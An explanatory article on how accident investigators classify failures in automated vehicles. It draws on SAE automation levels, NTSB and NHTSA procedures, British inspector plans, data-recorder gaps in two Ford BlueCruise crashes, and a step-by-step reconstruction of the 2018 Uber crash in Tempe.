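# How accident investigations classify failures of perception, monitoring, authorisation and fallback in autonomous vehicles and robots

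## What accident investigators classify

When an automated vehicle or robot has an accident, investigators try to establish whether the failure lay with the machine, the people supervising it, or the companies and rules behind both. They often find more than one failure in a single crash. In March 2018, a test car driving itself struck and killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, while an employee sat in the car to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the crash under four safety issues, which it lists in *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*: the abilities and limits of the driving system, the company's test procedures and its oversight of the employee, the company's safety culture, and state and federal policy on testing.

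### The driving task as a chain

An automated vehicle drives in a series of steps. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) sense the surroundings. Software detects an object, classifies it as something such as a pedestrian, lorry or plastic bag, tracks it to work out its speed and heading, and predicts where it will go next. A planner then chooses a path and a speed, and the vehicle acts through its steering, brakes and motor. Real systems merge some of these steps. If a developer has trained a single network to turn sensor data directly into steering commands, an investigator may find no separate outputs from the intermediate steps to inspect.

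Each step uses the output of the one before it, so an early error can affect every later step. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Reed, 2022), a taxonomy of incidents that the research company TRL produced for the UK Department for Transport, gives the example of a vehicle that pulls out of a side road because it has misjudged the speed of the cross traffic. The decision to pull out was wrong, but the error began in perception. Reed reduces the chain to three questions: whether the vehicle detected everything it needed to know in time, if so, whether it proposed a suitable action, and whether it carried out that action correctly. He counts misjudging another road user's future movement as a perception error, so his category of perception covers everything from sensing to prediction.

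The outcome alone rarely shows which part of the system failed. In 2019, a low-speed shuttle on trial in Utah made an emergency stop for no reason and threw a passenger to the floor, cutting and bruising the passenger's face. According to Reed, a needless stop like this could happen because the vehicle wrongly predicted a pedestrian's movement, wrongly decided to brake, or had brakes that did not respond as they should.

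### Who should have been watching

Second, an investigator needs to know who had which job. The usual reference, *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) from the engineering standards body SAE International, divides driving automation into six levels.

| Level | SAE's name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who performs the fallback |
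|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Human | Human | Human |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | System does one, human the other | Human | Human |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | System | Human | Human |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | Human, when the system asks |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | System | System | System |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | System | System | System |

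The important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, or partial automation, the human driver must watch the road and intervene. From Level 3 upwards, the vehicle has an automated driving system (ADS), which does the whole driving task without anyone having to watch. At Levels 3 and 4 it does so only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it is designed for. Level 5 has no such limits.

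Fallback is what the human or the system does when normal automated operation cannot continue. Under SAE International (2016), it is triggered when a failure affects the driving task or the vehicle exits its operational design domain. Either a person or a system must then continue driving, or the vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. At Level 4 the vehicle must manage this alone. *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the US car industry's association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, gives the example of a vehicle confined to a city centre or a military base that develops a fault and moves itself to a safe location.

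The user's role is harder to define at Level 3. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* lists the person in the seat as responsible for responding to requests to intervene in good time, and to certain failures in the vehicle itself. Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation* reports that the revised standard also allows for some automated fallback at this level. An investigator therefore has to check how the particular system was designed before deciding that its user failed to respond.

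After a crash, the relevant SAE level is that of the feature running at the time, since one car may have features at several levels. Emergency braking and other systems that intervene only for a moment fall outside the scale because they do not take over the driving. The levels describe the roles that people and systems are meant to have, whether or not they fulfil them. In SAE's own example, a driver who uses adaptive cruise control and stops looking at the road still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. Investigators therefore need evidence of who was actually watching the road, because the scale shows only who should have been.

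The same behaviour can therefore be a failure at one level and proper use at another. A person who reads a phone behind the wheel at Level 2 has stopped providing the supervision that the design depends on. At Level 3 the same person may be using the car as intended, and investigators instead examine whether they took over when prompted. Test vehicles complicate this distinction. A car being developed for Level 4 is meant to need no human supervisor, but the prototype may depend on a safety operator, a person employed to supervise it and take over if it errs.

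### Four classes of failure

Given these roles, failures can occur in perception, monitoring, authorisation or fallback. No agency uses exactly this list, and authorisation is not an official investigative category.

| Class | What went wrong | Where it tends to appear in official findings |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The machine did not form a correct picture of its surroundings in time | Limits of the driving system; perception error |
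| Monitoring | A human whose job was to watch did not watch, or did not step in | Inattention, distraction, overreliance, poor oversight of safety operators |
| Authorisation | A human wrongly permitted an action that the machine had held back from | Remote operation, human factors, operating procedures |
| Fallback | The response to a fault or to an exit from the design domain came too late, failed or added to the harm | System design, emergency procedures, the defect described in a recall |

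Authorisation arises mostly with vehicles that have no driver on board. A car that cannot interpret a scene may stop and request help from a remote employee. This is called remote assistance if the employee answers a question or gives advice and the car goes on driving itself, and remote driving if the employee steers, brakes or accelerates. SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) lists terms for remote support among the main additions in that year's revision. In British law, "authorisation" has a different meaning, the state's approval of a vehicle to drive itself.

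The classes partly cover two of the four safety issues in the Tempe crash. The limits of the driving system include perception, and oversight of the employee belongs under monitoring. The other two issues, safety culture and government policy, lie behind the failures and fit no class. The NTSB's other completed case of this kind is a self-driving shuttle's crash in Las Vegas in November 2017, on its first day of testing with passengers. The NTSB listed the shuttle's capabilities, its operational procedures, and how people designed and approved the test. These headings are so coarse that "operational procedures" could cover a failure of monitoring, authorisation or fallback, and only the full report can settle which. The classes also have no place for a vehicle that perceives everything correctly but plans badly, or whose brakes do not respond. Those are errors of decision and action in Reed's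 scheme, and an investigator should record them as such.

### What each kind of inquiry may conclude

Several bodies may investigate the same crash, and their conclusions carry different weight. The NTSB investigates to explain why an accident happened and does not assign legal liability. It first publishes a preliminary report, which gives early facts but no cause. Its final report contains findings, which are conclusions on particular points, including factors it has ruled out. The final report also gives a probable cause, which is the NTSB's formal statement of what caused the accident, and often contributing factors, which rank below the probable cause. US law bars litigants from using the NTSB's report as evidence in a civil suit for damages.

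In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, an engineer with some 30 years in self-driving safety, expects a preliminary report within 30 days of an NTSB investigation opening and a final one after 12 to 24 months. The final report makes recommendations that nobody has to follow. Koopman contrasts this with investigations by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, which can lead to recalls. The Board addresses each recommendation to a particular company or agency and grades the reply. Koopman counts six recommendations, the oldest from 2015, on which it rated the response of NHTSA or its parent department unacceptable. The lack of enforcement is a weakness if the Board is judged by what changes, but it does not make the findings less reliable as an account of what happened.

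NHTSA asks a narrower question: does a product have a safety defect that requires a recall? Its defect investigations move through stages:

- In a preliminary evaluation the agency collects complaints, crash reports and the manufacturer's own data. Opening one means that there is enough to ask about, and no more.
- An engineering analysis is a deeper study, with inspections, tests and further demands for information.
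- A recall obliges the manufacturer to notify owners and remedy the defect, for automated vehicles often with a software update. Manufacturers start many recalls themselves, some of them under pressure from an open investigation.
- A recall query examines whether an earlier recall covered enough vehicles or actually cured the problem.

A recall establishes that the manufacturer or NHTSA has determined that a defect exists, but not that the defect caused a given crash. Closing an investigation without a recall does not mean that NHTSA has certified the product as safe. NHTSA and the NTSB can also be at different stages on the same problem. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, recalled its software in December 2025 after NHTSA looked into its cars passing stopped school buses, and Koopman judges that the recall did not fully fix the fault. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car passed a school bus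 that was loading pupils in Austin, Texas. In April 2026 the NTSB still listed that case as ongoing and had not determined a probable cause. It also listed as ongoing a case from Santa Monica, California, in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old.

Companies commission accident reports too. After one of its driverless taxis dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, Cruise hired a law firm to examine its dealings with regulators and an engineering consultancy to find the technical cause. Such consultants may see logs and code that outsiders do not. But the company chooses the questions, pays for the work and decides what to publish, so these reports are better evidence of how an accident happened than of the company's responsibility for it.

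Police ask whether a person committed an offence, and courts decide guilt or who must pay, so their categories may not match the engineering ones. Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), an article from a London law firm, examines the taxis that Uber and the AI company Wayve put on London's streets on 3 September 2026 with a safety operator at the wheel. British law makes the insurer pay, without proof of negligence, when a vehicle that is driving itself causes an accident. A vehicle counts as driving itself if it is in a mode that no individual controls or needs to monitor. The firm's tentative view is that the rule does not cover these taxis, because a human supervises them, however little that person touches the controls.

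### Britain's statutory inspectors

In Britain, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the Secretary of State to appoint civil servants as inspectors dedicated to investigating automated vehicle incidents. Their main purpose is to identify, understand and reduce the risks of harm from these vehicles. Establishing blame or liability is not part of that purpose. Their reports may include findings from which a reader could infer blame, but may not express an opinion on it.

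An incident qualifies for investigation if it caused, or could have caused, damage to a person or property, so near misses are included. An inspector may demand information from anyone and forbid them to disturb evidence, but needs a warrant to search premises unless the matter is urgent. The inspector may also require the police to hand over material and to let the inspector interview a witness first, even one the police suspect of an offence.

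However, the incident must involve an *authorised* automated vehicle, one that the state has approved to drive itself. A crash at SAE Level 2 would therefore fall outside the inspectors' remit. A crash of a supervised prototype without that approval, such as the one involved at Tempe, seems to fall outside it too.

*Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, the government's December 2025 call for evidence, sets out plans to model the inspectors on Britain's existing air, marine and rail accident investigation branches and have them issue non-binding recommendations. A separate in-use regulator would enforce the rules, with powers to fine a company or to suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation. A firewall would stop that regulator from obtaining the inspectors' evidence. As in aviation, the reasoning is that people speak more freely to an investigator who cannot punish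 them.

None of this appears to be in force yet. The official online text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* marks the section on the inspectors' purpose as "prospective", though the date of that marking is uncertain. In June 2026 the minister Simon Lightwood announced a consultation on the Act's central safety principles, which hold automated vehicles to at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, expected to put the principles before Parliament in 2027. The trade body techUK, in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, expects consultation on the rest of the framework around the turn of 2027.

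### A scheme drawn up before the accidents

The British plans had a technical forerunner in the studies that TRL delivered to the transport department in June 2022. They dealt with low-speed vehicles at SAE Level 4, travelling at no more than 20 mph without an operator on board. Reed's starting point was statistical. Great Britain had one person killed or seriously injured for every 13 million miles driven in 2019, and a handful of slow shuttles would take a very long time to cover enough miles for a comparison. His answer was to record lesser events as well, in seven types adapted from an American study that had followed 100 instrumented cars for a year and logged 69 crashes, 761 near-crashes and 8,295 milder incidents:

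1. Collision: contact with any object, at any speed, with a measurable transfer of energy.
2. Near-collision: someone has to make a rapid evasive manoeuvre.
3. Safety critical event: someone has to take milder avoiding action, still beyond normal driving.
4. Proximity conflict: the vehicle comes extraordinarily close to someone or something and nobody reacts, as when it overtakes a cyclist with too little room.
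5. Non-conflict critical incident: the vehicle does something risky with nobody near, such as veering into an empty oncoming lane.
6. Safety-relevant violation: for example, running a red light.
7. Road rule violation: for example, stopping in a yellow box junction.

Collisions have five grades of severity, from a brush against a kerb to serious injury or death. Level 3 is the lowest grade that involves a report to the police. Reed classifies causes as errors of perception, decision and action by the driving system, or as one of four outside sources: human factors, the road environment, other road users and cyberattack. He wants the outside causes recorded so that nobody blames the driving system for them by mistake. The response depends on severity. After a death, the operator would withdraw every vehicle of that type within an hour. A near miss with a pedestrian would halt operations only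 at that location, and a wheel briefly over a white line would be added to a monthly count.

The scheme has no separate heading for monitoring, presumably because these vehicles have no human on board to do it. Wrong authorisation would not be distinguished from other "incidents caused by / during remote operation", a single example under human factors.

Arnold and Perren (2022), in a companion volume of *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, designed a four-stage process for responding to incidents. Somebody would report the incident, a responsible body would respond and assess it, a team would investigate if the case merited it, and operators would refine their practice. Three inquiries could run in parallel. The police would look for offences by humans, the in-use regulator would test whether the vehicle met the safety claims behind its approval, and an independent authority would look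 for causes without assigning blame. Arnold and Perren wanted the independent authority to investigate every collision involving a vehicle with Level 3 automation or above at first, then look for patterns across cases as the data grew.

They also thought the manufacturer, with the operator's support, would probably work out the causes in the regulator's inquiry, because it understands the system and holds the data. The regulator would then depend on a company with a stake in the findings. Under the government's 2025 plan, the inspectors and the regulator would each collect their own evidence, which partly addresses this problem.

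## Establishing what happened and who was in control

To classify a failure, investigators need to know what the vehicle and the people did in the seconds before the crash. They first secure the data, then convert the timestamps from different clocks to a common time. From these they build a timeline showing who or what controlled the steering and speed, and who was watching the road, at each moment.

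The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) shows how incomplete that timeline can be. It covers two crashes in early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit stationary vehicles at highway speed at night. Both cars were using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, in hands-free mode. Ford had fitted more recorders than US law requires, but some of the facts investigators needed were missing from all of them.

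### Securing the records

In both cities the police removed and read the car's airbag control module, but Ford had to retrieve and decrypt the data from the two modules that recorded BlueCruise and the driver's gaze. One of them required a tool that is not commercially available. Without Ford's help, according to the NTSB, neither the agency's investigators nor the police could have established even whether BlueCruise was on. Ford, which extracted much of the evidence, was a formal party to both investigations and had an interest in their outcome.

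Investigators could not obtain some evidence. Commercial equipment could not read the infotainment unit in the San Antonio car. Its driver also had a second phone with an internet-based number, and Google, which owns the number, had supplied no records despite several subpoena requests. In Philadelphia the police could not download data from the driver's phone, so investigators had a list of her calls but no record of what she did in other apps.

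Delay makes it harder to establish what happened. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. By then, nearby shop or traffic cameras may well have recorded over their footage.

### What each source can show

| Source | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder, usually inside the airbag control module | Speed, pedals, steering and seat belt in the last seconds | Often, whether automation was driving, and what it detected |
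| Automation log | Mode, detected objects, braking or warnings requested | Anything the manufacturer chose not to log |
| Telematics, the data a car sends to its manufacturer | A longer history of modes and alerts | Often, the crash itself |
| Cabin camera and driver monitoring log | Posture and direction of gaze | Whether the driver took in what was ahead |
| Road-facing camera | The scene ahead | What the driver or the software noticed |
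| Remote-assistance record | The car's request, the images sent, the reply and the time of each | What the remote employee understood |
| Third-party video | Positions, movements and lights | Who or what was in control |

The Ford event data recorders showed a steady speed and no braking or evasive steering in the five seconds before impact. They also recorded two items that the regulations do not require: automatic emergency braking was switched on, and the car had not requested emergency braking. With these two items, investigators can distinguish a driver who disabled the system from a system that did not respond to a hazard.

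Data from the BlueCruise module should have shown why the system did not respond, but the module in the San Antonio car recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested a sudden loss of electrical power, but police video showed the car's hazard lights flashing afterwards, and the NTSB never found out why the data was missing. The Philadelphia module stored only the last two seconds before impact, with camera images of 120 by 160 pixels. It recorded that the car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but not whether the warning reached the driver.

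Ford's telematics had gaps too. One programme sampled the car's speed and driving mode every second, but its San Antonio data stopped five and a half minutes before the crash, and it captured none of the Philadelphia trip. A second programme sent data only when the driver monitoring status changed. It captured alerts to both drivers in the last half minute, but its data did not show whether the driver or the system had caused a change of mode. That matters for classification because a driver switching off the automation is a different event from the system disengaging on its own.

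Investigators need to interpret the driver monitoring log carefully because it records the software's estimate of where the driver was looking. In Philadelphia, the software classified the driver as attentive, with high confidence, for the last five seconds before impact. The module also stored one photograph, taken two seconds before impact, that shows the driver holding an object resembling a phone at the top of the steering wheel.

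Physical evidence can fill some gaps. Neither a witness nor the Ford driver in San Antonio remembered lights on the stationary Honda, but NTSB laboratory staff found a stretched filament in one of the Honda's rear bulbs. A hot filament stretches when it takes a sudden shock, so either the brake light or the parking light was on. A missing record can also be useful. The impact in the Philadelphia crash was strong enough to trigger the recorder in a Toyota Prius that was struck, but the recorder held data only on three other events, which suggests that the car's ignition was off.

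### One clock and one timeline

Clocks disagree, and small differences can change the story. The Pennsylvania State Police put the Philadelphia crash at 3:20 a.m., while the Ford's data put it at 3:16. The driver had made a five-second phone call at 3:07, which was nine minutes before impact on the car's clock and thirteen on the police's. The NTSB used the car's time and aligned the telematics with the driver monitoring module. The main entries for the Philadelphia car then run as follows:

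| Time before impact | BlueCruise | Speed (mph) | Logged gaze | Who steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 min 53 s | Standby | 77.3 | Off road | Driver |
| 1 min 47 s | Off | 77.2 | Off road | Driver |
| 1 min 43 s | On, hands required | 77.7 | On road | System |
| 1 min 26 s | On, hands-free | 78.1 | On road | System |
| 26 s | On, hands-free, with an alert | 71.1 | Not determined | System |
| 23 s | On, hands-free | 71.1 | On road | System |
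| Last 5 s | On, hands-free | 70.9–72.4 | On road | System |

BlueCruise controlled the speed once it was on. Before that, the driver may have controlled it, or ordinary cruise control, which can run without BlueCruise. The driver was responsible for watching the road throughout, as is always the case at Level 2. No data exist for the 18 seconds between the last telematics entry and the first from the cabin module. Nothing probably changed during that gap, assuming data transmission was working.

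### Inferring a state that no source recorded

BlueCruise can run with a feature called Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, which adjusts the car's speed to the speed limit the car detects. A driver can set it to allow up to 20 mph above that limit. None of Ford's modules or telematics programmes recorded whether the feature was on or what limit it had detected.

The NTSB therefore tried to work out from each car's speed whether the feature was on. The Philadelphia crash happened in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, where the feature would have allowed at most 65 mph. The car was doing 71–72 mph, and its data showed that the driver was not pressing the accelerator, so the NTSB concluded that the feature was off. In San Antonio the car was only about 5 mph over the limit, so its speed was consistent with the feature being on or off.

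The Philadelphia inference depends on the NTSB's assumption that the car's camera had read the 45 mph signs. The car's map still gave the normal limit of 55 mph, and 55 plus 20 would have allowed 75 mph. The assumption is probably right, since the signs were clearly visible and Ford's software uses the camera's reading when it disagrees with the map, but nobody can check it. The classification depends on whether the feature was on. If it was off, the problem lay in a design that let BlueCruise run without it, and the NTSB named Ford's poor integration of the two as a contributing factor. If it was on and had missed the signs, there was a perception failure as well.

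### How missing records shift attention to the human

After almost any serious crash, investigators can interview the driver, order a blood test and request phone records. They can examine the software's state only if the manufacturer chose to record it and the recorder survived. Missing software data therefore tends to bias the classification towards human error.

In San Antonio, investigators had a record of the driver's gaze sampled five times a second, a photograph of his face, a record of two alerts and a roadside interview. They also knew that emergency braking was on and that the car had not requested it. They had no log showing whether the camera or radar had detected the Honda, or with what confidence. The NTSB still named the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor, but it had to explain that failure using Ford's description of the technology's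 limits and the speeds used in standard tests.

An ordinary police inquiry, without Ford's help, would have had proof that neither driver braked, but only the drivers' statements as evidence that the automation was on.

Gaps in the evidence can also favour the human. Records from the second phone might have counted against the San Antonio driver, and the Philadelphia log would have supported a claim of full attention if there had been no photograph. An investigator should therefore enter "unknown" for any state that no source recorded, and should not treat the absence of a recorded fault as evidence that the system worked.

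### Reporting crashes to the regulator

The national data have the same gaps. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes under its Standing General Order. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies to the manufacturers and operators on an attached list and covers ADS and Level 2 systems. The order covers a crash if the system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before it.

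The window includes crashes in which the driver or the system switched the automation off just before impact. It does not establish who was in control, because it also includes crashes in which the driver took over 20 seconds earlier. The order's definitions have also changed. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) lists a revised definition of "Engaged" among that year's changes.

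For Level 2 systems, a crash is reportable if someone dies or goes to hospital, if it involves a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, or if an airbag deploys. The version in force from 16 June 2025 made two changes that matter here:

- Companies now have five days to report any of these crashes. Before, they had one day for the most serious.
- A Level 2 crash no longer counts merely because a vehicle needed towing. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports, in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program but misses chance to address underreporting*, criticised the change. The NTSB's report still lists towing as a Level 2 trigger, but NHTSA's own supporting statement confines it to vehicles with an ADS.

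Companies must also report less serious ADS crashes, once a month, according to NHTSA's notice of May 2026.

The public sees only part of this. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026) objects that companies may claim confidentiality for the automation version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the crash narrative. An outside researcher would need all three to classify a failure. NHTSA's *SGO 2021-01 Data Element Definitions* warns that reports may be incomplete or unverified, and NHTSA acknowledges that companies have labelled Level 2 systems as ADS and ADS as Level 2. Reports can also omit the central fact, as Cruise's early reports of its 2023 crash omitted the dragging.

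The largest distortion comes from gaps in what manufacturers know about crashes. The reporting deadline runs from the day a company learns of a crash, so Ford could report the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened without missing the deadline. Ford's telematics did not transmit airbag deployment. A separate emergency-call feature registered the Philadelphia crash and the airbag deployment, but its data did not show whether BlueCruise was on. Ford therefore received the two facts that made a crash reportable, airbag deployment and BlueCruise use, through separate programmes that were not linked.

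The NTSB compared Level 2 reports from July 2021 to December 2025:

| Manufacturer | Reports |
|---|---|
| Tesla | 2,439 (about 85% of the total) |
| Two others | 99 and 60 |
| Eight others | 10 to 31 each on NHTSA's website |
| Nine others | Fewer than 10 each |

Tesla listed telematics as its source for 83% of its reports. Of the 35 Ford reports in NHTSA's archive, 16 came from drivers or their representatives and only two list telematics, and in the text of one of those two the driver is named as the source. Differences between the systems may explain part of the gap between manufacturers, but more than half of the 2023 models from nine other large manufacturers could have Level 2 features. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes. Tesla's total therefore depends on how reliably its cars report crashes as well as how often they crash, so it cannot be used to compare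 safety.

### What the NTSB wants recorded

The NTSB first asked for standard automation data in 2017, after a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida. NHTSA planned to consider adding such data to its rule on event data recorders, but dropped the plan in 2025. A separate amendment, issued in December 2024, lengthens the required recording from 5 seconds to 20 and raises the sampling rate from 2 to 10 times a second. On its own, it will give investigators a fuller record of the driver's pedal and steering inputs but no more information about the state of the automation software. The European Union has required new models since July 2022 to record the state of all safety and accident-avoidance systems. According to the NTSB, these recordings cover the 30 seconds before a crash.

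In March 2026 the NTSB closed its three recommendations from 2017 with the status "unacceptable action" and replaced them. In letters dated 14 April, it asked NHTSA to require new cars capable of Level 2 automation to automatically notify the manufacturer of any crash that meets the reporting order's criteria (NTSB, 2026). It also asked NHTSA to require these cars to record, at a minimum, whether the automation was available and engaged, any rejected attempt to activate it, alerts to the driver, and system faults.

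Those records would settle most disputes about who was in control. The minimum list omits speed-limit features such as Ford's, as well as what the sensors detected and with what confidence. Unless NHTSA requires more than this minimum, evidence of a perception failure will still depend on what each manufacturer chooses to store.

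## Locating a perception failure between sensor and brake

For the 2018 crash in Tempe, investigators had the kind of records that were missing for the two Ford crashes. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which was developing the test car's automated driving system, gave the NTSB a log of the objects the software had detected, with the label and predicted path it gave each one. An investigator can use such a log to trace an error from the sensors to the brakes.

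Uber had a stake in the outcome, and the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists one Uber employee and one Volvo employee as members of the group that examined the automation. Investigators found the logged vehicle movements consistent with data from Volvo's own recorders, but they had no similar second source for the labels and predicted paths.

The car was a modified Volvo XC90. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March it was driving itself north at about 45 mph, the speed limit, in the right-hand of two through lanes. Elaine Herzberg was walking a bicycle across the road from the median on the car's left, at a point with no crosswalk. To reach the car's lane she had to cross the start of two left-turn lanes and then the left through lane.

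### The recorded sequence

The final report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives these entries:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | First detection; radar estimates her speed |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static | Treated as a new object, velocity unknown |
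| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Static | New label, no tracking history |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane | Label retained |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and left lane | History lost at each change |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | New label, no tracking history |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane | Label retained |
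| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | System plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Steering plan no longer works; emergency recognised; one-second hold on braking begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Hold ends; alert sounds; system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel, which disengages the system |
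| 0.7 after impact | 37 | – | – | Operator brakes |

In the last second and a half, the car was slowing for a right turn on its planned route, not in response to Herzberg. The operator had been looking down until about a second before impact. It is unclear from the log whether the gradual slowdown planned at 0.2 seconds before impact had begun when the operator took the wheel.

Some of these figures differ from those in the NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, which put the first detection at about 6 seconds before impact and the emergency at 1.3 seconds. Two other differences affect the classification. The preliminary report, citing Uber, said that emergency braking was not enabled while the car drove itself and that the system was not designed to alert the operator. According to the final report, the system could brake hard in some emergencies and did sound an alert, though far too late. *Towards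 trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety research, still says that emergency braking was disabled. An investigator relying on the earlier account would record a missing function, when the problem was in the rules for using it.

### Detection worked

Radar detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away. The lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, at roughly 325 feet, and the NTSB gives the lidar's range as "over 100 meters (328 feet)". The sensors therefore detected her about as early as could be expected. No part of the system reported a fault during the trip.

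The pedestrian became visible in the recordings from the car's forward cameras only about two seconds before impact, but radar and lidar, which do not depend on street lighting, had registered her more than three seconds earlier. An early explanation was nevertheless that the car did not see her. *Enabling Pedestrian Safety using Computer Vision Techniques* (2018) assumed that Uber's systems had been unable to detect her, and tested object-recognition software on the dashcam footage that Uber released. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour found the visibility considerably better than the footage suggests.

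Misclassifying the failure leads to the wrong repair. A detection failure would call for better sensors or better night vision, but here the software had more than five seconds of sensor data and did not turn it into a correct prediction. *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn't Prevent the Deadly Arizona* (Meyer, 2018), an early press account, came closer. It relayed a report that the software had detected the pedestrian but decided that it did not need to react right away. That fits the log but omits the reason, which is that for most of the sequence the software predicted a path for her that did not cross the car's.

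### A wrong label and a lost history

The software failed to classify Herzberg correctly, labelling her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", its category for unknown objects, but never as a pedestrian. In its factual account, the NTSB attributes this to her crossing where there was no crosswalk. In its analysis, it says only that identifying objects is challenging for any automated driving system.

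The software could label a person as a pedestrian anywhere on the road, but it could not assign that person the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. A common retelling confuses these two abilities. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), for example, says the system "had not been programmed to classify a jaywalker". The NTSB contributes to the confusion by tying the missing label to the crosswalk, but in its analysis it states that the system could identify pedestrians and treats the missing goal as a separate limitation.

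The difference matters because the software predicted an object's movement partly from the label it had given that object. Each label usually came with a typical goal, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to continue along that lane. The software combined this goal with the object's tracking history (its previously detected positions) to generate several possible paths.

Whenever the label changed, the software treated the object as new and ignored its earlier positions. It had measured Herzberg moving sideways across the road, but after each change it started again from a single position. The software had no basis for predicting where an object labelled "other" was heading, so it assigned the object no goal and treated it as stationary. It disregarded such an object unless it was already directly in the car's path.

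Uber's software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk because its design did not account for jaywalking. It could still use such a person's observed velocity to predict that they would cross, but only if it kept detecting them and labelling them as a pedestrian. It never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian, so it could not correctly predict her path this way.

*What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024) attributes the failure to predict her path to the information lost with each new label. Judging by the log, this seems to be only part of the explanation. The label stayed at "bicycle" from 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, so the software could build up a second of history, yet it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The goal attached to the label seems to have outweighed the movement the sensors had measured. This is an inference, since the NTSB notes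 that the prediction drew on many more factors than its table shows. If it is correct, keeping the history might not have been enough without also changing the goals.

In the Tempe crash, tracking, in the narrower sense of following an object from moment to moment, continued until impact. In Cruise's 2023 crash in San Francisco, by contrast, tracking of the pedestrian dropped out two seconds before impact and was only intermittent after that, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

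The bad predictions then caused a planning error. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software classified Herzberg as "other" and treated her as stationary, partly in the car's lane. The planner generated a path to her right, the direction in which she was walking. Three tenths of a second later, that path no longer avoided her.

### The rules for emergency braking

The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. According to the NTSB, it never correctly predicted that a pedestrian was crossing the road. But it had classified her as a bicycle fully in the car's path, which was reason enough to brake. Two rules that Uber had built into the planner determined what happened next.

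Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require deceleration above 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, above 5 m/s³. When the system detected an emergency, it withheld its planned braking for one second, a step known as action suppression. During that second, the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. The system did not alert the operator when the second began.

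The other rule applied after that one second had passed. If braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision, the car braked up to those limits. If it could not, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact speed.

Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced action suppression because of false alarms. A system under development will sometimes detect a hazard that does not exist, and a car that reacts with an extreme manoeuvre creates a new danger. This concern may have had some basis. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves since September 2016, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB does not say whether needless braking played any part. Unnamed sources gave Business Insider another motive, saying that engineers were under pressure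 to tune the car for a smoother ride before a demonstration, but the NTSB made no such finding.

The NTSB accepted that a brief delay may be technically reasonable. It objected to combining the delay with a design that did not brake when a crash was unavoidable, which left the operator as the main protection in the worst cases.

### How much road was left

Investigators can work out from the log when the crash was still avoidable. The car was travelling at 44.3 mph, or 65 feet per second, 5.6 seconds before impact. At a constant speed it would have covered 364 feet in that time. The NTSB's figure of about 350 feet is a little lower, partly because the car slowed towards the end. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 63.4 feet per second, and was about 76 feet from the point of impact.

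A car's braking distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration. Tempe police determined that this car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At that rate, it needed 71 feet to stop from 44.3 mph, about a fifth of the distance available when radar first detected Herzberg.

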